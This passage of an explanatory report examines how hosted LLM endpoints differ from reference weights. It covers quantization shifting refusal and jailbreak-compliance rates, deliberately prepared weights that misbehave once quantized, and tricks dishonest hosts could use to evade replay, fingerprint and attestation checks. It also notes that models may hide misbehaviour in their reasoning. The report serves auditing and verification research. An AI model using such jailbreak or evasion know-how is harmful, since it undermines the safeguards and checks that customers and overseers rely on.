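| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
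| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |

Refusal rates barely changed down to 4 bits but collapsed at 2 bits, so an audit that stopped at 4 bits would have missed the drop. At 3 bits, DeepSeek-7B refused much less often and Llama more often. The 2-bit figures need some caution, because a model damaged that badly may write nonsense, which isn't a refusal but wouldn't help anyone planning harm.

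At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, or seven prompts, but individual responses flipped here as well. The model complied with about 23 of the 114 requests it had previously refused, so it must have newly refused about 16 others. A developer who relies on the model to refuse one kind of request could find that it now complies, even if its overall refusal rate barely changes.

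To find out what determines the direction of a change, Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters in two ways. In the *forced start*, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already written, and has to continue. In the *free start*, it receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to talk a model out of refusing, and begins its own answer. Kaya also measured needless refusals with harmless requests, some plain and some written in the style of a jailbreak. The table shows the change from BF16 to the default 4-bit copy, in percentage points:

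| Model | Harmful answers, forced start | Compliance with jailbreaks, free start | Refusals, plain harmless requests | Refusals, harmless requests styled as jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Two of these changes, Qwen2.5-3B's rise in harmful answers and Llama's fall in compliance with jailbreaks, passed the tests that Kaya had planned in advance. Llama's original and 4-bit versions behaved differently on 67 of the 400 jailbreak prompts. Only the 4-bit version refused on 54 of these, and only the original refused on the other 13. If quantization were equally likely to shift the response either way, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a million tries. But the 4-bit Llama also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, so it would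 be wrong to call it safer.

By comparison, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the forced-start prompts, but the changes roughly cancelled out, and no model's overall rate moved by more than 1.2 points. A few examples of a quantized model answering a request that the original refused therefore do not prove anything about its overall safety.

### Why audits of 4-bit models disagree

Kaya considered two explanations for the changes seen with 4-bit quantization. Any disturbance of that size might push a given model in a direction characteristic of that model, or the direction might depend on the exact pattern of rounding errors. To distinguish between them, he made copies of the model with artificial errors of the same size.

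If 4-bit rounding turns three weights of 0.70, −0.32 and 0.04 into 0.70, −0.30 and 0, the errors are 0, +0.02 and −0.04. A *mirror* copy reverses the signs of these errors, giving 0.70, −0.34 and 0.08. A *shuffled* copy applies the same errors to different weights, giving, for example, 0.66, −0.32 and 0.06. Other copies replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size.

The shuffled and random copies shifted in both directions, and their average effect was close to zero (+0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama). For each model, the mirror copy shifted the opposite way from the real 4-bit copy. Neither reversal was significant alone, but both mirror copies clearly differed from the real 4-bit ones. Scaling the real errors up or down changed the effect roughly in proportion. So the direction depends mainly on the particular errors a quantizer happens to make. There were only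 six shuffled or random copies per model, though, and Llama's three shuffled copies all shifted the same way as its real one, so some of Llama's change may be a general tendency.

If this is right, two sound audits of "4-bit Llama" can reach different results because they tested different sets of errors. Results from other quantizers fit this explanation. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's change but not Llama's, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither, even though another format with the same number of bits per weight did affect Qwen. Calibration data probably matters for the same reason, since methods such as AWQ and GPTQ round differently when calibrated on different sample texts. Some methods also retrain the model while quantizing it. *Q-resafe* (Chen et al., 2025) tested that kind of quantization with ordinary useful data and also with harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. A change in refusals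 may then come mostly from what the model learned rather than from rounding.

Ordinary quality checks poorly predict changes in refusals. When Kaya applied half the real rounding error to Llama, the probabilities the model gave to normal text hardly changed, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points. MXFP4 damaged those probabilities more than any other format but left Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behaviour almost unchanged.

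The choice of judge can also change the size of a result. Kaya used another language model to judge whether answers were harmful, then labelled 400 pairs of answers himself. For Qwen2.5-3B's forced start, the increase was 6.2 points using the model's labels and 19.4 points using Kaya's, with a range of 6 to 33. Much of the gap came from answers that reached the 128-token limit just after they had begun to comply, which Kaya usually labelled harmful and the model often did not. Kaya was the only human labeller, so his figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but both sets of labels showed an increase.

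A model's truthfulness score can fall even if it doesn't invent more facts. Mekala and colleagues had models write short biographies and checked the facts in them. The 8-bit models scored about the same as the originals, and the 4-bit models scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower. Most of that loss came from answers with no checkable claims, which counted as zero. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of such answers rose from 29% in BF16 to 52% with BNB-nf4, so the quantized model had mainly become less informative.

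The damage described so far is accidental, but someone can also deliberately prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly once quantized.

### Large models trained for low precision

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that hosts sell for demanding work. The accuracy results cover models of up to 72 billion parameters and suggest that larger models usually tolerate quantization better, although Llama 3.1 70B shows that this isn't reliable. The evidence on refusals is more limited, because Kaya's models had at most 4 billion parameters. Refusals rose in some of them and fell in others, so these results are a poor basis for predicting even the direction of the change in a model a hundred times larger.

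The experiments also started from 16-bit models and rounded them afterwards, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss with its expert weights already in MXFP4. When Liu and colleagues applied MXFP4 to models that had not been trained for it, even the 32B model lost 12 points. That result does not apply to gpt-oss at its native precision, because gpt-oss adapted to the rounding in training. Liu and colleagues also rounded the activations and the KV cache, which OpenAI's format does not round.

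The results are more relevant when a host goes below the precision of the release, for example by serving AMD's version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with its 4-bit activations. In the experiments with smaller models, rounding the activations as well as the weights was the step that degraded the models most. Training a model to cope with rounded weights doesn't obviously prepare it for rounded activations. But the 4-bit endpoints that Artificial Analysis tested in autumn 2026 were as accurate as their references, so careful quantization of recent large models can evidently preserve accuracy. Those tests did not measure refusals, and Kaya's study does not cover models trained for low precision.

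Batch noise affects large models, as the 80 answers from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 show, and low precision can add to it. Some FP8 engines use one scale for all the activations in a batch, so a single large value in one customer's request makes the rounding coarser for every other request in the batch. Xin and colleagues point out that batch-invariant serving in FP8 therefore needs either a separate scale for each token or scales fixed in advance.

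## Checking a host's computation by replay, attestation or proof

Benchmarks and statistical tests judge an endpoint by its behaviour, so a host that behaves well during the test will pass. Other methods check the computation behind a particular answer. They give stronger evidence, but most of them need the host's help, and each leaves something unchecked:

| Method | Who must cooperate | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
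|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with a shared seed | The host accepts a seed and discloses how it samples; the checker has the weights | The reference deployment would have picked the same tokens, apart from rounding | Answers that nobody replays |
| Fingerprints of internal states | The host records and sends extra data; the checker has the weights | The right model processed the text | Whether that model also wrote the text |
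| Zero-knowledge proof | The host runs special proving software | A specified calculation on particular weights gave this result | Whether it was the right calculation to specify |
| Attested hardware | The host uses suitable chips and lets others inspect its software; the customer trusts the chip maker | The machine loaded particular code and, in some designs, particular weights | Bugs in that code, and physical tampering |

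### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues call their replay method Token-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". It relies on the way most engines draw a token, by adding seeded random numbers to the scores, which is called Gumbel-max sampling. If token *i* has logit ℓᵢ and random number *gᵢ*, and the temperature is *T*, the engine picks the token with the highest total:

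$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

If the random numbers follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly the probability that ordinary sampling would give it. A verifier who has the seed and the weights can recalculate the totals and see which token the host should have picked. The score of the host's actual token *t* is the distance between its total and the highest one:

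$$\text{score}(t) = \max_i z_i - z_t$$

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the host should return the second token. A host that does so scores 0, and one that returns the first token scores 0.3, the difference between the totals. Rounding errors usually produce much smaller scores, because they mostly change which token is returned when the totals are nearly tied. A token that top-k or top-p should have excluded gets a fixed maximum score.

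The verifier feeds the prompt and the host's answer through the model in a single pass, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again one token at a time.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models, with roughly a million tokens for most set-ups. They report that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between host and verifier. A high match rate is weak evidence by itself, because one candidate for the next token is usually much more likely than the rest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 85% of tokens matched even when the host used the wrong seed, and 93% matched when it used 4-bit weights. In a 300-token answer, an honest host with a 98% match rate would differ from the verifier in about six places, and the 4-bit host in about 21. The verifier has to average the scores over enough tokens to tell the two apart.

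The next table shows how many tokens that takes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. A value of 1 means perfect separation from honest hosts and 0.5 means guessing, counting only cut-offs that would falsely flag at most 1% of honest batches:

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
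| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main result, a value above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, comes from a looser measure that includes cut-offs with many false alarms. A careful auditor would want closer to 1,000 tokens, which is still only a page or two of text.

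Differences between honest set-ups make it harder to tell them from dishonest ones. For the two smaller models, changing the chip or the engine made almost no difference. Honest set-ups varied more for Qwen3-30B-A3B, probably because it is a mixture of experts, in which a small numerical difference can send a token to another expert. Its match rate fell to 97% when the host used A100 chips and the verifier H200s. With Hugging Face's software in place of vLLM, the rate fell to 95%, slightly below that for a host that had quantized its KV cache to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of the honest group for their main results. That is a judgement about how much variation to accept, and a host that used this software in good faith could fail the test. When both sides had the same chips and engine, the test reliably detected even the small change in temperature within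 a few thousand tokens.

The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler test, which needs no seed, measures how probable the host's tokens are under the reference model. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a host that served a 4-bit model and adjusted its temperature until the average probability reached the expected value. The simpler test failed to detect this, but Token-DiFR still detected it.

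They also simulated a bug that ignored the model's scores on 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top few. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score did not reveal the mildest version, which chose between the top two tokens, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores detected it within 10,000 tokens. Operators therefore need to monitor more than the average to catch rare faults.

### What customers can replay today

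Hosts do not usually publish enough about their sampling for a customer to replay ordinary requests. At temperature 0 there is no random draw to reproduce, so the verifier needs only the weights and the answers. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues used temperature-0 replay to check five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, sending each one 2,000 prompts and replaying about half a million tokens per host.

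Groq's scores fell between those of a local BF16 copy and a copy with an 8-bit KV cache, which is consistent with its advertised precision of close to BF16. SiliconFlow advertised FP8 and scored like a local FP8 copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the BF16 reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. As with the statistical tests, a high replay score therefore shows that a host's set-up is different, but not that it is worse.

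A dishonest host could also serve the real model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other temperature. To close this gap, hosts would have to accept a seed with each request and either disclose their sampling code or adopt a common version, such as vLLM's. Speculative decoding complicates replay further. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to replay one form of it, in which the host records how it accepted each token, but they did not test it.

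Outsiders cannot replay a model whose weights are closed, but its developer can. Anthropic, where one of the DiFR researchers works, could have replayed a sample of Claude's answers on a correct implementation during the top-k fault of August 2025. The wrongly chosen tokens would have received high divergence scores, which could have exposed the fault before customers' complaints did.

### Fingerprints of internal states

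Comparing tokens can miss small differences between two computations, because both usually produce the same word even when the activations inside the model differ. A host could save these activations for a verifier to compare with its own, but the full record is very large. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final layer alone produces 262 kilobytes for every 32 tokens.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a host's computation using a 258-byte record for every 32 tokens. The host takes the 128 largest activations in the final layer, since rounding noise mostly disturbs the small ones, and stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. The verifier runs the same text through the model and counts how many of the 128 values differ in their exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. Honest runs on different chips and software differed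 in at most 28 exponents, below the cut-off of 38. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67, and a different model changed at least 125.

TOPLOC is weaker at detecting quantization. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between FP8 and BF16, and did not test compressed KV caches. Karvonen and colleagues propose an alternative called Activation-DiFR, in which the host and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random projection. The projection reduces thousands of activations to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between activation vectors. The verifier then measures the distance between the host's numbers and its own. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, and an 8-bit KV cache from 16. It needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

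Neither kind of fingerprint can show that the model wrote the text. A host could use a small model to write the answer, run the real model over the finished text once, and send genuine fingerprints. Figures from Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this could still save the host a good deal, because processing finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it. They nevertheless argue that the trick would be pointless, since the host would still have to pay for running the real model. Ong and colleagues list it among the tricks TOPLOC cannot detect. An auditor who suspects deliberate cheating therefore needs to check the sampling as well, for example with Token-DiFR.

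### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a host's computation without having the weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the host to one set of weights without revealing them. It then proves mathematically that its result follows from those weights by a specified calculation. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing else about the weights.

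The obstacle is the amount of work needed to make the proof. This is typically at least a thousand times the work of the computation itself, according to Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. For zkLLM, the most often cited system, the published times are 986 and 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to validate a proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as the time to make one. The second description is more plausible, since such proofs are meant to be quick to check.

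Ong and colleagues multiply these times by 2,000 tokens and conclude that one long answer would need 23 days for one stage and 18 days for the other. These estimates are probably too high, because they assume a separate proof for every token. A single pass over the finished text computes the scores at every position, so one larger proof could in principle cover the whole answer.

More recent systems are faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a developer trained a model, also reports proving times for parts of a pass over 512 tokens. These were 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer, so that many machines can work in parallel, and a verifier can check 12 layers in about 22 milliseconds. The proving times might be acceptable for an occasional audit but are far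 too long for every message in a chat, and the largest of these models is much smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

A proof also covers only the specified calculation. Most systems require the host to rewrite the model in a form of arithmetic that suits the proof, which Ong and colleagues say lowers the model's quality and rules out fast engines such as vLLM. The proof then covers this altered version of the model rather than the original. The proof must also refer to the right weights, or a host could give a valid proof of running the wrong model. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for services that grade other models' answers, therefore checks the weights used in the proof against a registered commitment and ties the proof to the request and the quantization settings.

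Anchuri and colleagues give up some certainty for speed. In their method, the host commits to every activation it computed. The verifier picks a random value in the output and checks that it follows from the values feeding into it and the correct weights. The verifier then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Checking isolated values at random worked badly, because two models' activations often differed noticeably only in the later layers.

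This takes the host milliseconds rather than minutes. The check is meant to catch a model that behaves very differently from the right one, and Anchuri and colleagues do not claim it catches every small change. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values, which the developer of a closed model might not accept.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, an area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip computes its hash, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs the hash with a key built into the hardware. The signed hash is called an *attestation*. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected software.

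Recent NVIDIA chips extend this protection to the graphics processor. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B on one H100 with and without it. The protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by about 15% with one request at a time. A busy host could therefore attest every answer with little loss of throughput, whereas zero-knowledge proofs would be impractical.

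Attestation shows only that a machine loaded particular files. An attested server running the official Kimi K2 weights on vLLM 0.11.0 would have passed every check and still lost most of its tool calls because of the template fault. A host can include more of the serving stack in the attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public list of approved hashes for the model, the prompt template and the engine. An auditor could then tell that a template had changed, but not whether it was correct.

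Random sampling also limits what an attestation can show. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that an attestation can tie an answer to a machine without showing that the model would give that answer again. To show that, the attestation would also have to cover the sampling settings and the state of the random-number generator.

The customer also needs to know which hash to expect. If the software is secret, the customer learns only that "something with this digest [hash] is running" (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*). Even open weights can be a problem once somebody has quantized them, because the developer's signature covers the original files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular collections of quantized models in GGUF, a format people mostly use to run models on their own computers. None recorded enough for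 an outsider to reproduce the quantized files exactly. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four of the collections, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would solve much of the problem.

The hardware can also fail. Imamura cites an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the signing keys from current chips, which lets the attacker forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and a host that runs its own servers has that access even though it is the party the customer is trying to check. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral company, such as a large cloud provider, own the machines.

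### Hosts that offer attestation

A few hosts already sell attested inference, usually to customers who want privacy, but their attestations do not always cover the model. Tinfoil (2026) says its Modelwrap system covers the model. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, binds it to the server, and lets the customer's software check it on every request. It says it has seen no other provider offer this. According to Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the attestation measures the firmware and the core of the operating system, and the server mounts the disks that hold the weights as read-only.

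Venice, another service that offers private inference, provided a narrower guarantee. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026), an outside audit from August, found that the attestation covered neither the serving software nor the model weights. Venice's route also recorded whether the check of the next server had succeeded, but did not block the request if it had failed. A customer could hold a valid attestation and still not know which model was answering. *Is private inference real yet?* also reported that a request to Venice for an attestation for gpt-oss-120b timed out, and that no attestation was available for another model.

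### Tying a test result to the weights

Attestation can also connect a published score to the model that a customer later uses. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) presents a prototype. The developer loads its weights into an enclave and an auditor loads the test, and neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, test code and test data. This statement goes into a public log. When the model later answers a customer from an enclave, another statement links the prompt and answer to the same weights and score. This works for closed models because the weights stay secret.

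The prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but their prices imply about 48 times ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens). The lower figure matches ordinary processors without the enclave. Enclaves that include graphics chips should remove most of the extra cost.

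Memory limits also forced the team to test a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the 16-bit version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. In their design, the enclave can quantize the model itself and certify that the copy came from the original. The developer may then deploy the original and present the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. That claim is too strong for safety tests, because the certificate only shows where the copy came from, and in Kaya's experiments 4-bit copies sometimes refused noticeably more or fewer requests than their originals.

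Others have since developed the idea. *PAL*M* (2026) defines an attestation that a particular model, tokenizer and test set produced a given score. Tinfoil (2026) has worked with Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on running an auditor's tests on a lab's secret weights inside an enclave. Imamura outlines how a host could attach an attested score to a closed model behind an open-source server, although his prototype checks only short Python programs.

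Imamura also warns that a developer could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so that each certificate would be genuine but the published set would be misleading. To prevent this, he proposes that customers or regulators specify in advance which tests they require and with which settings.

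## What claims about the reference weights say about a hosted model

An attestation can tie a test score to particular weights and software, but almost no published score comes with one. To judge whether a score applies to a given endpoint, readers have to rely on the developer's or an outside evaluator's description of the test, and most of these descriptions leave out something important.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

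OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the number format of the weights, the chat format and the reasoning effort behind each benchmark score. It does not name the engine or the hardware that ran the tests. It also gives no reasoning effort for the refusal tests, which it describes only as the models' default performance. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other companies will build the systems around these models. It warns that some of them will have to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own API and products. OpenAI is therefore not promising that its safety results hold wherever the models run.

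Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the card for a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, gives more detail about settings. Moonshot used maximum reasoning effort and a temperature of 1.0 throughout, with a top-p of 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for agent tasks. The card lists the agent program used for most of the coding scores, but not the host or engine that produced them. It also has no safety results, so a company that hosts K3 can't cite a refusal rate from it.

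*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the fullest description of a test set-up. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. They deliberately avoided Z.ai's API and the independent hosts, and warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

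CAISI, a government evaluator, served the 8-bit version because Z.ai itself "seems" to serve that one. CAISI had to infer this from a listing on OpenRouter, a third-party gateway.

To rule out configuration errors, CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's own scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME. This check is sensible but limited. CAISI's GPQA Diamond score has a standard error of two points, so the scores could match despite a loss of three or four points. Neither exam normally involves tools, so a fault like the one in vLLM's parser, which discarded valid tool calls from Kimi K2, would not affect either exam score. It would still lower CAISI's results in software engineering and hacking, where the model uses tools.

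CAISI has disclosed less about other models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) lists the chips, the month and the settings, but not the number format. It also reproduced the GPQA Diamond score. CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking gives the month and refers readers to an earlier report on DeepSeek's models for the methods. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights locally in that earlier work, so it may have done the same with K2 Thinking.

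CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the hosting set-up limited which tests they could run. They had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

| Source | Number format | Engine | Where the model ran | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on gpt-oss | 4-bit experts | Not named | Not stated | Card dated August 2025 |
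| Moonshot AI on Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations | Not named | Not stated | No date for its own runs |
| CAISI on Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated | Not named | Not stated | November 2025 |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not stated | Not named | Cloud-based H200 and B200 chips | April 2026 |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | FP8 | Not named | CAISI's cloud servers | Report dated July 2026 |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Not stated | Not named | Hosting set-up not described | July 2026 |

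The most serious omission is the engine, because changing the engine alone can move a score by many points, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr found. Without such details, even a small difference between scores is hard to explain. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's run of ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, and 24% in the joint assessment about two weeks later. If both scores are about equally precise, the difference is roughly two standard errors. It could be due to chance, a change in the test program or a change in how CAISI served the model.

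With closed models, results also depend on which version the evaluator tested. CAISI tested the Claude and GPT models through cloud APIs. For most of the ability tests, it used versions with system-level safeguards switched off, and for the refusal tests it used the public configuration. Each choice suits its purpose, but no customer can buy a service that matches both sets of results. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that scored 38.1% on ExploitBench had no outer filters, while the public version has filters that may prevent it from reaching that score.

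A similar problem affects Moonshot's comparison of K3 with Claude Fable 5. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, K3 scored 42% and Fable 5 scored 35%. But Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which Moonshot concedes may have lowered its score. The card does not define a fallback. If it means a weaker model took over, then the score published for Fable 5 partly measures another model.

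### From a published score to an endpoint

People who judge an endpoint by a published score are relying on an argument like this:

1. These weights, run this way, scored *S*.
2. This endpoint has the same name as those weights.
3. Therefore this endpoint will score about *S*.

Besides the two premises, the conclusion requires the endpoint to run the same weights, or a copy that the test cannot distinguish from them, with matching settings wherever those affect the test result. This must be true of every machine that might receive the customer's request, on the day the customer sends it. *S* must also be a good measurement, so a single run of a 30-problem exam is not enough.

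How closely the settings have to match depends on the test. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-120b at all three levels of reasoning effort:

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, without tools | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 47.9% | 52.6% | 62.4% |
| General knowledge in Yoruba | 49.7% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| General knowledge in French | 79.6% | 83.3% | 84.6% |
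| HealthBench Consensus (health conversations) | 90.6% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

A host that always uses medium effort, as Azure once did by mistake, would score 12.5 points lower on the mathematics exam and about ten points lower on fixing software. It would score almost a point higher on the health conversations, probably by chance. OpenAI's result for health conversations therefore applies fairly well to that host, unlike its mathematics result.

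The customer's own program is also part of the set-up. Kimi K3 is designed to receive its earlier messages back in full, including the reasoning. In an example from Moonshot AI, the model lists five numbers in its reasoning but tells the user only three, and the user then asks for the other two. If a gateway has stripped out the reasoning, the model cannot answer, however well the host runs the weights.

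The argument is still reasonable as a guess about ability, since about three-quarters of the endpoints that Artificial Analysis tested in autumn 2026 were in line with their references. But the share varied a lot by model, and the tests did not cover refusals.

### What the weights can do at most

Published claims about a model concern the most its weights can do, how reliably a particular service refuses or obeys, or what an average user gets. Serving faults affect each kind of claim differently.

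A claim that a model cannot do something dangerous concerns the upper limit of what its weights can do. OpenAI, for example, concluded that gpt-oss-120b falls short of the level it calls "High" in biology and in hacking. To test this, it trained copies of the model to comply with unsafe requests. It further trained the biology copy in web browsing and on expert data, and the hacking copy on security challenges. It ran both at the highest reasoning effort. No ordinary host does this much to bring out a model's abilities. Serving faults usually cut answers short, lose tool calls or add errors, so if the model cannot do something in OpenAI's tests, it almost certainly cannot do it on a faulty endpoint.

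A hosted model can perform better than its evaluation suggests if the host or customer runs it better than the evaluator did. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probable lower bounds because better software around the model could raise them substantially. Epoch AI reports that changing the agent program alone moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a short prompt from Z.ai on how to lay out its answer to a mathematics problem, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

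The greater danger is that an evaluator tests on a bad endpoint and concludes that the model is incapable. A single success on any host is good evidence that the weights can do the task, but a failure could be caused by the host. In Artificial Analysis's tests, for example, one GLM-5.3 endpoint lost most of the model's score on science questions because of a tight output limit. An evaluator who used only that endpoint might report that GLM-5.3 poses little risk in advanced science, even though anyone who downloaded the weights could get the full ability.

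OpenAI met a milder version of this problem when it asked whether gpt-oss-120b would add much to the biological abilities already available in open models. SecureBio, an outside assessor, compared a specially trained copy of the model with DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI ran its own follow-up comparisons, partly because the browsing software for the DeepSeek model introduced some uncertainty. A fault that lowered DeepSeek's results would have made OpenAI's release look like a bigger advance than it was. That error would have favoured caution, but in a test of DeepSeek's own risks, the same fault would have made the DeepSeek model look safer than it was.

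### How reliably a service refuses or obeys

A refusal rate depends on the particular service much more than an upper limit on ability does. Faults can raise or lower it, as happened with Kaya's 4-bit copies, and a weaker model won't necessarily refuse more.

In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output at least 96.7% of the time in every category of the standard set of harmful requests. On a harder set of realistic conversations, it did so 81.7% of the time for violent wrongdoing and 69.2% for non-violent wrongdoing. The model probably refuses blunt requests by a wide margin, while the harder conversations presumably contain many close decisions, which quantization is more likely to reverse.

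The chat template can affect how well the models follow instructions because OpenAI trained them to rank instructions by who gives them. The system message ranks highest, followed by the developer's message and then the user's. In one test, an instruction forbade the model to say a certain phrase, and a user tried to trick it into saying it. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, resisted 79.3% of the time when the instruction was in the system message and 66.1% when it was in the developer's message. For gpt-oss-120b, the position made almost no difference. A host whose template put a customer's instructions in a lower-ranked message could therefore weaken them on gpt-oss-20b but not on gpt-oss-120b, without changing either model's weights.

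A parser fault can also stop a safety result from holding for a hosted model. OpenAI did not train the gpt-oss models to keep their reasoning free of objectionable content, partly because such training might teach them to hide misbehaviour. It therefore tells developers to filter the reasoning before showing it to users. If a host's parser puts the reasoning into the answer field, a user may read material that OpenAI's policies would exclude, even when the model's actual answer is a refusal.

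How much refusal rates matter depends on who is using the model and whether its weights are open. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its refusals, so a host that serves the model faithfully does not stop a capable and determined attacker. Claims about the worst that someone could do with an open model therefore rest mainly on the weights' maximum capabilities. Refusal rates matter more to a school or clinic that buys access from a host and relies on the model's behaviour. They also matter more for closed models, because an attacker cannot download the weights and has to get past the service's safeguards.

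### What an average user gets

A claim about the average user depends on how much traffic each endpoint handles, which settings customers leave at their defaults, and what they ask. Neither the developer nor a benchmark can supply all of this information. Most published scores come from runs at the highest reasoning effort, so they are a poor guide for people who keep a lower default.

An average can also be wrong for large groups of users. According to OpenAI's figures, switching gpt-oss-120b from high to low reasoning effort lowers its score on general knowledge questions by 5 points in French and 12.7 in Yoruba. A host that tested only in English or French might reasonably decide that low effort was good enough, but the drop for its Yoruba-speaking users would be much larger than the one it measured.

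### How evaluators choose where to run a model

In Epoch AI's experience, the choice of host is the largest source of variation in scores for open models. The developer's own API is the obvious place to test, but it often gives weaker data security guarantees than independent hosts, so an evaluator with secret test questions may not want to send them there. The alternative, which Epoch describes as slow and costly, is to try several independent hosts, see which one reproduces known scores, and hope that host has set everything up correctly.

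Differences between hosts could bias comparisons of a model's scores on public and secret questions. If evaluators send the public questions to the developer and the secret ones to independent hosts that serve the model slightly worse, the model will do worse on the secret questions. It would then look as if the developer had trained it on the public ones.

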